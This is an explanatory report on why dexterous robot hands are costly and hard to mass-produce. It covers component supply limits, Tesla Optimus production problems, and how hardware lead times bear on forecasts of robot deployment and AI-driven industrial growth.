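The cheapest hands with about twenty motors now cost far less than research hands did, but the spread is enormous.

| Hand | Price |
|---|---|
| Shadow, 20 motors | over $100,000 |
| Sharpa Wave, 22 motors | about $50,000 |
| Allegro, 16 motors, on its launch in 2012 | about $16,000 |
| Chinese tendon and direct-drive hands, typical in 2026 | over 100,000 yuan ($14,000) |
| Dex5-S, 22 motors, 2026 | about $6,500 |
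| Chinese linkage hands, typical in 2026 | 20,000–50,000 yuan ($2,800–7,000) |
| OYMotion's small hand, September 2025 | 8,888 yuan ($1,250) |
| Cheapest six-motor linkage hand in Pei's survey | about $930 |

Prices fell mainly because new companies entered the market with cheaper designs, not because the Shadow Hand got cheaper. The $6,500 hand costs much less than what GGII calls typical for its type, so its price is a poor guide to what most buyers pay.

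The small module that drives each independent joint usually costs over 1,000 yuan, according to GGII analyst Gao Chang. The motor costs from under 400 yuan to more than 1,000, the gearbox about 300 and the screw 300 to 700. Six modules, enough for a simple linkage hand, cost nearly 10,000 yuan. Twenty-two modules at 1,000 yuan each would cost about $3,100, roughly half the price of the Dex5-S.

People in the industry think hands should make up only 10 to 15% of a humanoid's cost. For a robot that costs 80,000 yuan to build, that leaves 4,000 to 6,000 yuan per hand, less than Gao's figure for the modules alone. Yet the $930 hand already sells for about 6,600 yuan, so its maker must either pay much less for parts than Gao's figures suggest or make little or no profit. Zhang Qi, deputy general manager of the hand maker OYMotion, offers some support for the first explanation, saying that the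 simplest finger motors already cost only around 100 yuan. He adds that pressing suppliers to cut another 30 or 40 yuan would mainly reduce their research spending.

Good touch sensors can cost more than 10,000 yuan, which is more than OYMotion's whole hand, but parts are only some of the cost. Workers assemble most hands manually, so a more complicated hand takes more steps and fails inspection more often. Development costs are also spread over few units. GGII counted 19,200 dexterous hands sold in China in 2025. Even at an average price of 50,000 yuan, those sales would total less than a billion yuan ($140 million), split among many companies and their suppliers. Gao thinks bringing costs down through volume will take longer than two or three years. She also points out that a gripper can do most of the simple jobs robots took on first, which keeps the market for hands small.

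The price of whole humanoids has fallen faster. Unitree's H1 cost about $90,000 when it appeared in 2023. The G1 followed in 2024 at $16,000, and the R1 in 2025 at $5,900, since cut to about $4,200. Each was also smaller than the last, at roughly 47, 35 and 25 kg, but the launch price per kilogram still fell about eightfold in two years. The basic G1 and R1 have no working fingers, so their prices don't include the cost of working hands.

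### Four parts that are hard to make in volume

An ordinary electric motor has copper wire wound around iron teeth. Its magnets pull on the teeth, which makes the motion slightly jerky, and the iron adds weight to the rotor. A coreless motor has no iron in its rotor, only a thin cup of glued copper wire, so it turns smoothly and has little inertia, which matters in a highly geared finger. Maxon in Switzerland and Faulhaber in Germany have long made the best ones, and Chinese makers such as Moons' now compete with them.

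Production capacity for the better coreless motors grows slowly because the wire is extremely fine and nothing supports the winding until the glue sets. A factory needs specialised winding machines and has to balance rotors that spin tens of thousands of times a minute. The makers' traditional customers, such as medical device companies, buy in modest numbers. Tesla puts 25 actuators in each of its robot's forearms, so 20,000 robots a week would need a million small motors a week for the hands alone. All the robot hands sold in China in 2025 contained perhaps 115,000 to 420,000 motors in total, assuming 6 to 22 per hand.

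A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a strong push along a straight line. Several threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut, and the shaft moves forward as the nut turns, or the other way round. If the motor and gears supply a torque τ, the shaft moves a distance *l* per turn, and a fraction η of the power gets through, the push is

*F* = 2πητ / *l*

With τ = 2 N·m, *l* = 5 mm and η = 0.8, the screw pushes with about 2,000 N, enough to lift 200 kg. The same formula applies to a ball screw, whose balls touch the thread at small points. Rollers share the load over many more contacts, so they tolerate heavier loads and the shocks of walking.

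A roller screw shares its load across many threads only if they match almost perfectly. Steel threads deform by only a few micrometres under load, so a thread cut slightly too shallow carries almost no load and its neighbours wear out early. Makers usually harden the steel before grinding the threads to shape. The inside of the nut is the most difficult part to grind, because the small grinding wheel sits on a slender arm that bends unless the passes are light. Suppliers include the Swiss company Rollvis and Germany's Schaeffler, and several Chinese firms are expanding. To make many more screws, suppliers first need more precision thread grinders, which only a few companies build. Designers can avoid roller screws by using geared rotary joints, as Unitree does in its small humanoids.

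Nearly all strong small motors contain magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help the magnets keep their magnetism when they get hot, as they do in finger motors. China makes about nine tenths of the world's supply of these magnets. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a government licence for magnets containing these heavier elements, and the government can take up to 45 working days to decide. A new magnet factory elsewhere takes years to build and still needs the refined metals, which also come mostly from China. In October 2026, Musk still listed Chinese restrictions on magnets among Optimus's problems, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

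Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but their field is about a third as strong as that of rare-earth magnets, so a motor that uses them needs about three times the volume for the same torque. A motor that size might fit in a leg but wouldn't fit in a finger.

A six-axis force sensor measures the push in three directions and the twist around three axes, usually at a wrist or ankle. It is a block of metal with thin beams that bend slightly under load. Strain gauges on the beams change their electrical resistance as they stretch, and the electronics combine the signals *v* into the forces and twists *f*:

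*f* = *Cv*

*C* is a table of at least 36 numbers, which the maker finds by applying known loads in many directions. Each sensor needs its own table because no two are exactly alike. Skilled workers often glue the gauges on by hand, and calibration adds time per unit. The American company ATI is the best-known maker, and Chinese companies sell cheaper versions. This sensor is the easiest of the four parts to do without, because robots can also estimate force from motor current or camera images.

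A scarce part can become common when another product creates demand for it, as hobby drones did for the cheap motors Katz used. Chinese makers of robot hands have some of the same advantage because their suppliers grew up serving smartphones and electric cars (Spider's Web, *Słaby punkt robotów namierzony. Wszyscy patrzą na głowę, a chodzi o dłonie*). But phones and cars use few roller screws and few finger-sized motors that have to push hard all day.

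### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has had to design many of these parts itself. *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that the motors, gears and electronics were all custom designs. On an earnings call transcribed by AllMind, Musk said that the difficulty of increasing production is proportional to the newness of the parts, and that "everything" on Optimus is new. With electric cars, Tesla could at least buy wheels and mirrors from existing suppliers. The newness of the parts may be why his forecasts for Optimus have been so far off.

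| When | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 or so robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | missed |
| January 2025 | about 10,000 robots built by the end of 2025 | missed |
| 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | 2025 target reportedly dropped |
| September 2026 (press report) | more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | several hundred a week in August |
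| October 2026 | 20,000 a week, in a year or more | production just starting |

*Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) gives the first two targets. Longport reported the third, and said Musk had given up on the 2025 figure mainly because of the hand's design. The plan for 50,000 robots in 2026 is also out of reach, because even making 500 a week from August to December would add only about 11,000.

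The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* (September 2026), the most detailed account of the production problems, reported that output had risen roughly tenfold in a few months but that Tesla still struggled to build the robots reliably. TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026), which relays the report, says output rose from several dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred. The figures come from unnamed sources, and Tesla hasn't published a count.

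Optimus's hands were a central bottleneck. According to KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine*, the hands and forearms contain more than a hundred screws and other small parts that workers still fit manually. Automated machines can't align some of them precisely enough. The line therefore runs slower than planned, and some new robots need immediate rework.

Hand-fitting alone shouldn't stop Tesla. If each arm has 100 hand-fitted parts and each part takes 20 seconds, one robot takes about 67 minutes. Building 500 robots a week would then need 14 full-time workers for this step, and even 20,000 a week would need only about 560. Errors are probably a bigger problem. To illustrate with invented error rates, if workers fit each of the 200 parts correctly 99.9% of the time, 82% of the robots come out right the first time, but at 99.5% only 37% do. Parts that are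 slightly hard to align can therefore slow a whole line.

The touch sensors are unreliable too. KultureGeek reports that Tesla has designed a replaceable glove with the sensors built in, due in a version planned for 2027, so that a broken sensor doesn't require replacing the whole hand. The design suggests that Tesla expects the sensors to fail well before the rest of the hand.

Suppliers can't deliver some parts in the quantities Tesla needs, and Tesla still depends on Chinese companies for several components. American restrictions on importing humanoid robots may protect Tesla from rivals, but they don't give it another source of parts.

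In October, Tesla told shareholders that production had begun on its high-volume lines at Fremont, California, and that the robots made there were the first it had built to production quality, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). If so, the hundreds of robots a week in August were not of production quality, and that figure is better evidence of assembly speed than of how many usable robots Tesla can make. The announcement did not give a number of units or a price.

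Tesla converted the factory quickly. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May, and Tesla removed the old equipment in 46 days. It said in its second-quarter update that construction for Optimus had begun. Production started by 21 October, less than six months after the last car. Tesla has also had plenty of money for the work. It expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion in 2025, although that also covers robotaxis and other projects.

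Raising output will take much longer than preparing the building. Musk says most of the equipment for a million robots a year is in place, but Tesla still has to work through problems with about 10,000 parts and production details. In cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026), he expects it to take at least a year, perhaps a little longer, to reach 20,000 robots a week, and says parts of the design are still changing. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the goal. Design changes may force Tesla to rebuild tools and requalify suppliers, so the date depends on how soon the hand's design is final.

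The difficulty of making hands limits how many robots Tesla builds, but it doesn't fully explain how little the robots do. Tesla keeps most of them for testing and data collection. According to TradingPedia, Tesla has trained its AI on more than 500,000 hours of data, yet Optimus still does only precisely defined tasks in controlled settings. Tangermann reports that it can take days to learn a basic task. The first customers will lease the robots, so that Tesla can take them back for repairs and upgrades, and will use them for warehouse work similar to that in Tesla's own factories. If hands became easy to make, Tesla would have more robots, but it is far from clear that it would have enough work for them.

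Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Tuddenham that the barrier to dexterous hands is "production-grade reliability at scale" and that customers care more about load capacity and durability. Agility's Digit therefore uses simpler end effectors that a technician can swap.

### Counting robots and hands

Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to filings for its stock market listing. These are the most reliable sales figures from any large humanoid maker, because a company going public must provide audited accounts and can face penalties for false statements. At 300 to 500 robots a week, Tesla would pass that three-year total in about 11 to 19 weeks, but Unitree's customers paid for their robots, while Tesla is mostly its own customer. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025, but that is the company's own count of robots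 made, which is weaker evidence than a filing on robots sold.

The only figures for hand sales are unaudited estimates from market trackers. GGII estimates 19,200 for 2025. Pei cites 19,000, but this may well be the same count, so it doesn't confirm GGII's figure. Pei also cites a forecast of 70,000 for 2026, and GGII expects 430,000 by 2030. If both forecasts are right, sales will grow more than threefold in 2026 and then by about 57% a year.

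One manufacturer's reported output makes a large increase in 2026 plausible. LinkerBot, a Chinese company founded in 2023, already makes thousands of hands a month, according to Spider's Web, which cites Reuters. At just 2,000 a month, it would make more hands in a year than GGII counted in all of China in 2025. LinkerBot also shows that a new company can reach that volume in about three years with Chinese suppliers nearby. Tesla's output is on a similar scale, since 300 robots a week would need about 31,000 hands a year, not counting replacements.

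Hand sales don't measure how many humanoids are doing useful work. The hands sold in China in 2025 were enough to equip at most 9,600 robots with two each, but many went to laboratories, and some humanoids have no working hands. Sales will become harder to interpret as robots start regular work and need replacement hands. A robot that wears out a pair every six weeks uses about 17 hands a year, so 10,000 such robots would account for about 170,000 hand sales a year.

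## What hardware lead times imply for forecasts of physical AI

A forecast of when useful general-purpose robots will arrive has to include the time engineers need to design and test better machines, plus the time factories need to make them in large numbers. AI may shorten the design work a good deal. A better control policy can also get more out of existing robots, which partly makes up for the robots that haven't been built yet.

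### Speeding up the design of a hand

Suppose that building and testing physical things takes a share *f* of the time in a development project, and that AI does everything else *k* times as fast. A project that used to take a year now takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*k* years, so

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up.

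| Share of time spent building and testing | Everything else 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If half the work is physical, even an AI that thinks instantly can only double the pace.

Hand makers rarely report how they divide their time, so any value for *f* is a rough estimate. New designs seem to take about a year. Boston Dynamics introduced its four-digit Atlas hand a year after describing the three-digit one, and Unitree launched a new humanoid each year from 2023 to 2025.

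Endurance tests could fill much of such a year. The ORCA team opened and closed its hand 3,500 times in five hours. At that pace, a test of 300,000 cycles takes 18 days and a test of a million takes 60. Reproducing a year of warehouse work, about 3.3 million grasps, would take more than six months. A team that runs three tests of a million cycles each, one after another, and fixes what broke after each spends half the year on testing, not counting the time to make parts. For an industrial hand, *f* could easily be 0.5 or more. A laboratory hand that nobody expects to last needs no such test, so 0.2 is more plausible.

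AI might shorten the physical part too. If it makes building and testing *m* times as fast, the first *f* in the formula becomes *f*/*m*. With *f* = 0.5, *k* = 10 and *m* = 2, the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 3.3, which is more than even an instant AI could achieve if building and testing stayed at their current speed. A team could run several designs side by side, which would reduce the number of rounds but not the length of each. It could also test at heavier loads. By the rule for ball bearings, doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth, so a 60-day test takes about a week. But an overloaded motor may burn out in a way it never would in normal use, and a short test misses slow changes such as rubber going hard. An AI that could recognise early signs of wear might end tests sooner, though it would first have to learn those signs from hands that people had run until they broke.

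New kinds of actuator probably have a larger *f* than a new arrangement of ordinary motors. Inference Magazine describes several that ARIA is funding. One would replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets, another would use clutches to let several joints share a gearbox, and a third is a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but currently needs a very high voltage. The magazine expects AI to be very useful in choosing materials and layouts, and to "minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles". It doubts that a simulation can fully replace a month of hard use, about the length of the endurance tests above.

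One reader of that article objected that AI may not need to do much robotics research. People learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so an AI that had matched people at everything else could pilot existing robots. This would remove much of the software work but help only with jobs that a human operator can already do with those robots.

### Updating robots and building them

A company can send a new policy overnight to every robot it owns. If the update doubles the output of 10,000 robots, it adds as much as building another 10,000, which would take a factory making 300 a week about eight months. A gain of this size is realistic on some jobs, since Physical Intelligence more than doubled its robots' throughput by training alone.

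Software can raise a robot's output only so far. On Holson's household tasks, a person would do roughly 8 to 19 times as much in an hour as Physical Intelligence's robot. A policy that closed the whole gap would raise output as much as doubling the number of robots three or four times, and factories that doubled production every six months would achieve the same increase in about two years. Software can probably close only part of the gap, because some of it comes from the robot's gripper. The gripper also can't get into the shirt sleeve, which no software update can fix.

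Busier robots also wear out faster. If hands last six weeks, 10,000 two-handed robots need about 3,300 replacements a week. A software update that doubles the robots' pace could double that number overnight, faster than the factory could expand hand production.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), makes a similar distinction between copying software and making machines, but he thinks both take decades to spread. He says software typically needs 20 years or more because businesses are slow to change how they work. He heard a talk about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987, first rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxis in 2012, and says Waymo now has permission for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had thought so in every one of his examples.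 Generative AI fits this pattern poorly, because it has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But its users already owned phones and computers, whereas hardly anyone owns a robot with hands.

### From 300 robots a week to 20,000

Tesla reportedly made several hundred Optimus robots a week in August 2026, and Musk wants 20,000. Starting from 300, the number of doublings is

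log₂(20,000 / 300) ≈ 6.1

If output doubles every six months, this takes three years, but the doubling time is uncertain. Unitree's yearly sales of robot dogs grew about tenfold between 2022 and 2025, doubling roughly every 11 months. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, uses SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a benchmark. Its total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, from 46 to 582, which he considers very high for a complex technology.

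| Output doubles every | Basis | Years to 20,000 a week | With an extra year for parts factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 months | needed to meet Tesla's goal of late 2027 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | assumption | 3 | 4 |
| 11 months | Unitree's robot dogs | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 26 months | Falcon 9 launches | 13 | 14 |

Counted from August 2026, the middle two rows give dates between 2029 and early 2033. The rocket deserves less weight because every launch needs a customer or a load of satellites. The robot dog is a closer comparison, although it has no hands and its maker could buy most of what it needed from existing suppliers.

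The extra year is needed only if growth has to stop while suppliers build factories for screws and small motors. Suppliers who start building now could have them ready in time, but they would be betting on Tesla's forecasts, and Tesla has missed most of its forecasts for Optimus.

Replacement hands could need more factory space than new ones. If Tesla built 20,000 robots a week, it would need 40,000 new hands a week. Once a million robots were at work, it would need another 333,000 a week to replace hands that lasted six weeks, or about 33,000 if they lasted fourteen months. A forecast of robot numbers therefore depends heavily on the hands' cycle life, which few forecasters mention.

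### What Brooks has predicted, and how he has done

Brooks publishes dated forecasts about robots and reviews them every year. In his January 2026 review he repeats a prediction from spring 2025 that deployable dexterity will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing, and that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He still thinks deployed robots may improve markedly before 2036, because they are now far below even a pathetic standard.

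Brooks made his older forecasts on 1 January 2018. In July 2026 he gave his verdict on several of them, some ahead of time, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| A robot, or robot part, that can | Forecast in 2018 | Brooks's view in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| provide dexterous hands for general sale | between 2030 and 2040 | open |
| get around almost any US home | laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026; expensive product no earlier than 2030 | open, with no demonstration yet |
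| help elderly people physically with several tasks | no earlier than 2028 | correct, 18 months early |
| carry a parcel from a van into a house | in use no earlier than 2028 | correct, 18 months early |

Brooks scores his own forecasts, and a forecast of "no earlier than" is hard to get wrong because any further delay confirms it. His 2040 deadline for hands could prove wrong, and he adds "I hope!" to it. Still, people called these forecasts pessimistic in 2018, and he now thinks they were a little too optimistic overall.

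His reasons for doubting humanoids have held up less well than his dates. In January he listed batteries that last minutes rather than hours, and robots that can't recharge themselves. But makers were already advertising several hours of battery life, and UBTech had shown a humanoid changing its own battery in 2025. Neither limitation matters much to his prediction about hands.

Brooks also cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects robots in 10% of American homes by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. A factory that made 300 a week in August 2026 and doubled its output every six months would have made just under 5 million by the end of 2030, most of them in the final year. Several large makers growing that fast could together reach 13 million, but each would need buyers for a robot that can look after a home.

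### Other dates for robots

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Levine gave a median estimate of five years, or 2030, for a robot that runs a household. He was more interested in when robots would start doing paid work and learning from it, and he hoped to see something useful in the field within one or two years, which means by some time in 2027. In May 2026 his company still described its box-folding and coffee stations as experiments.

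Patel pointed out to Levine that Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and that they are still rare. Levine replied that machine perception in 2009 worked in demonstrations but failed in unfamiliar places, and that it now generalises far better. Brooks uses the same history to predict decades of delay, so much of his disagreement with Levine is over whether the comparison is fair.

When Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most manual work, Levine said he expected robots to take on a widening range of tasks alongside people, as coding assistants did. He didn't estimate their share of the labour market. His date is therefore for when robots will be competent, and he treated the number of robots as a separate question. When discussing that number, he asked how many iPhones there were in 2001, six years before Apple sold the first one.

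A reporter for Understanding AI who spoke to many roboticists in 2026 expects it to take "many years — maybe even decades" for robots to overcome all the obstacles to replacing human workers. Many of the obstacles the reporter lists concern software. In May the reporter watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and the company had to train it separately on every new product. Galbot says that newer installations are twice as fast. Better hands wouldn't remove the need for this training, but reliability and repair costs, which are also on the list, depend directly on hardware.

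Lepora (2025) forecasts the next generation of touch sensing. He expects the last fifteen years' work on electronic skins, camera-based sensors, soft materials and robot hands that can feel to continue at first, followed by disruptive change across all of robotics and AI. His optimism about a sudden change is interesting because he builds touch sensors and knows how slowly they have improved.

Musk's forecasts have the worst record of those that have come due, since Tesla missed all its Optimus targets for 2025. To reach its current goal of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would have to double output every eleven or twelve weeks for more than a year. Output grew about that fast in the first half of 2026, but from a very small base, and Tesla doesn't count the robots it was building then as production quality.

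Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, made a more skeptical forecast that is still open. He didn't expect Tesla to have a mass-market robot within 15 years, that is, before late 2038, because he thought learned control improved one task at a time and nobody knew which form of robot would sell. Tesla's production lines are now running, but its first customers will be companies that lease the robots, so it is still some way from a mass market.

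The scenario *a 2032 takeoff story* has household robots reaching a "Waymo-2025" stage between 2028 and 2030. In 2025, Waymo ran services in five large American cities and relied on remote staff to help its cars. A household robot at that stage would be a real product for some people in some places, which is compatible with both Levine's date and Brooks's doubts.

### Dates for AGI that leave out hands

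Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most work, include little about robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey defines AGI by performance in mainly non-physical occupations, so its median expert forecast of 2050 does not predict when robots will match plumbers or nurses.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question that depends more directly on dexterity. It asks when the first general AI system will arrive, and one condition is that the system can, with suitable robot hardware, assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. In late July 2026 the forecasters' date was October 2032, about four years after their date for a "weakly general" AI that needs no robot. The general AI question includes other hard tests, so the model car may explain only part of the gap.

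Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because it would have had to master real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He says hardware is not the bottleneck. His evidence is that factory arms have been more precise than people for half a century, that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with hooks. Once the workers are machines, factories can also redesign jobs made for fingers so that tools mounted on an arm can do them.

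This evidence is good on what one well-chosen machine can do, but weaker on wear. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If the robot also used up nearly $100,000 of hands and other parts a year, as Optimus reportedly did in training, it would still pay for itself in about ten weeks. But a robot that got only an eighth as much done would save about $33,000 a year in wages, less than the parts would cost. So the reported wear is affordable if the robot is about as productive as a person, but not if it is as slow as the robots that attempted Holson's tasks.

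### How fast robots could build robots

Some forecasters expect robots to multiply much faster than any company has made them so far, because robots would work in the factories that make them. The economist Robin Hanson described an earlier version of this idea in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that factories can often double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, so if they could also make the workers, the supply of people would no longer limit growth.

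Binder estimates the speed from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. A one-product version shows the method. Suppose making $1 of goods uses up *a* dollars of goods, including worn-out machines, and needs *b* dollars of plant. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at a rate of

*g* = (1 − *a*) / *b*

With invented values of *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.72, *g* is about 0.69 a year, so output doubles every year. Binder's full calculation, based on a method of the mathematician John von Neumann, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years once he allows for construction time. He estimates slower growth than Hanson's factories suggest because he counts the whole supply chain, including mines and power stations.

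The start would be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of AGI. If Tesla's output doubled every six months, going from 300 robots a week to 10 million a year would take a little over nine doublings, or nearly five years, which is not far from Binder's timeline.

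Binder deliberately assumes no new technology. This makes his forecast conservative about growth but optimistic about hands, because his model includes time to build a factory but none to design a hand that lasts. He does consider the chance that some tasks resist automation, and says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the speed-up formula again, with *f* = 0.05 and the other tasks taking no time. If today's hands left one task in five to people, the limit would be fivefold. That would still be enormous growth, but production would reach the limit after little more than two doublings. He would reply that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. That seems plausible for tasks that need a new tool, and less certain for those that need fingers as strong and durable as a person's.

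In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill divide an industrial explosion into three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss a case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week, and how natural resources would limit that growth. Such an economy would grow more than 300-fold while one hand ran through a million cycles, so engineers could hardly test machines as they do now. Growth that fast would probably come from machines quite unlike current robots. The first phase needs no dexterous robots, so AI could change physical industry considerably while robot hands were still poor.

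The scenario *AI 2027* gives the earliest dates. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, AI systems become superintelligent by early 2028 and automate most of the economy by about 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its writers, describe the scenario as roughly their mode, the single most likely course of events, which can be much earlier than their median date. Kokotajlo has a good forecasting record. In 2021 he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But those forecasts were about software and computing, so they are little evidence of how well he can predict the output of robot factories.

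Tesla hopes to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. If it did, and automating the physical part of the economy took 50 million robots (a round number for illustration), output would have to double about every 15 weeks for two years to build them all by the end of 2029. By then it would exceed 2 million a week. Other makers would help, and a superintelligent AI might simplify the design or convert car factories quickly. Most of a rich country's economy is not manual work, so AI could automate a majority of it by value with far fewer robots. The scenario's date is therefore easier to defend for office work than for work on building sites and hospital wards.

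According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics expect automation to take longer because of factory construction times and regulation. A reader of Inference Magazine's article described a fuller version of the sceptics' scenario, in which superintelligence arrives while robots are still too few and too crude for most jobs. People then have to build the laboratories, power plants and factories that improve the robots, and the cycle speeds up until it no longer needs people. He expected a substantial delay between the arrival of superintelligence and that point but gave no figure. The doubling times above suggest production alone would take several years, and longer if the first mass-produced hands need redesigning.
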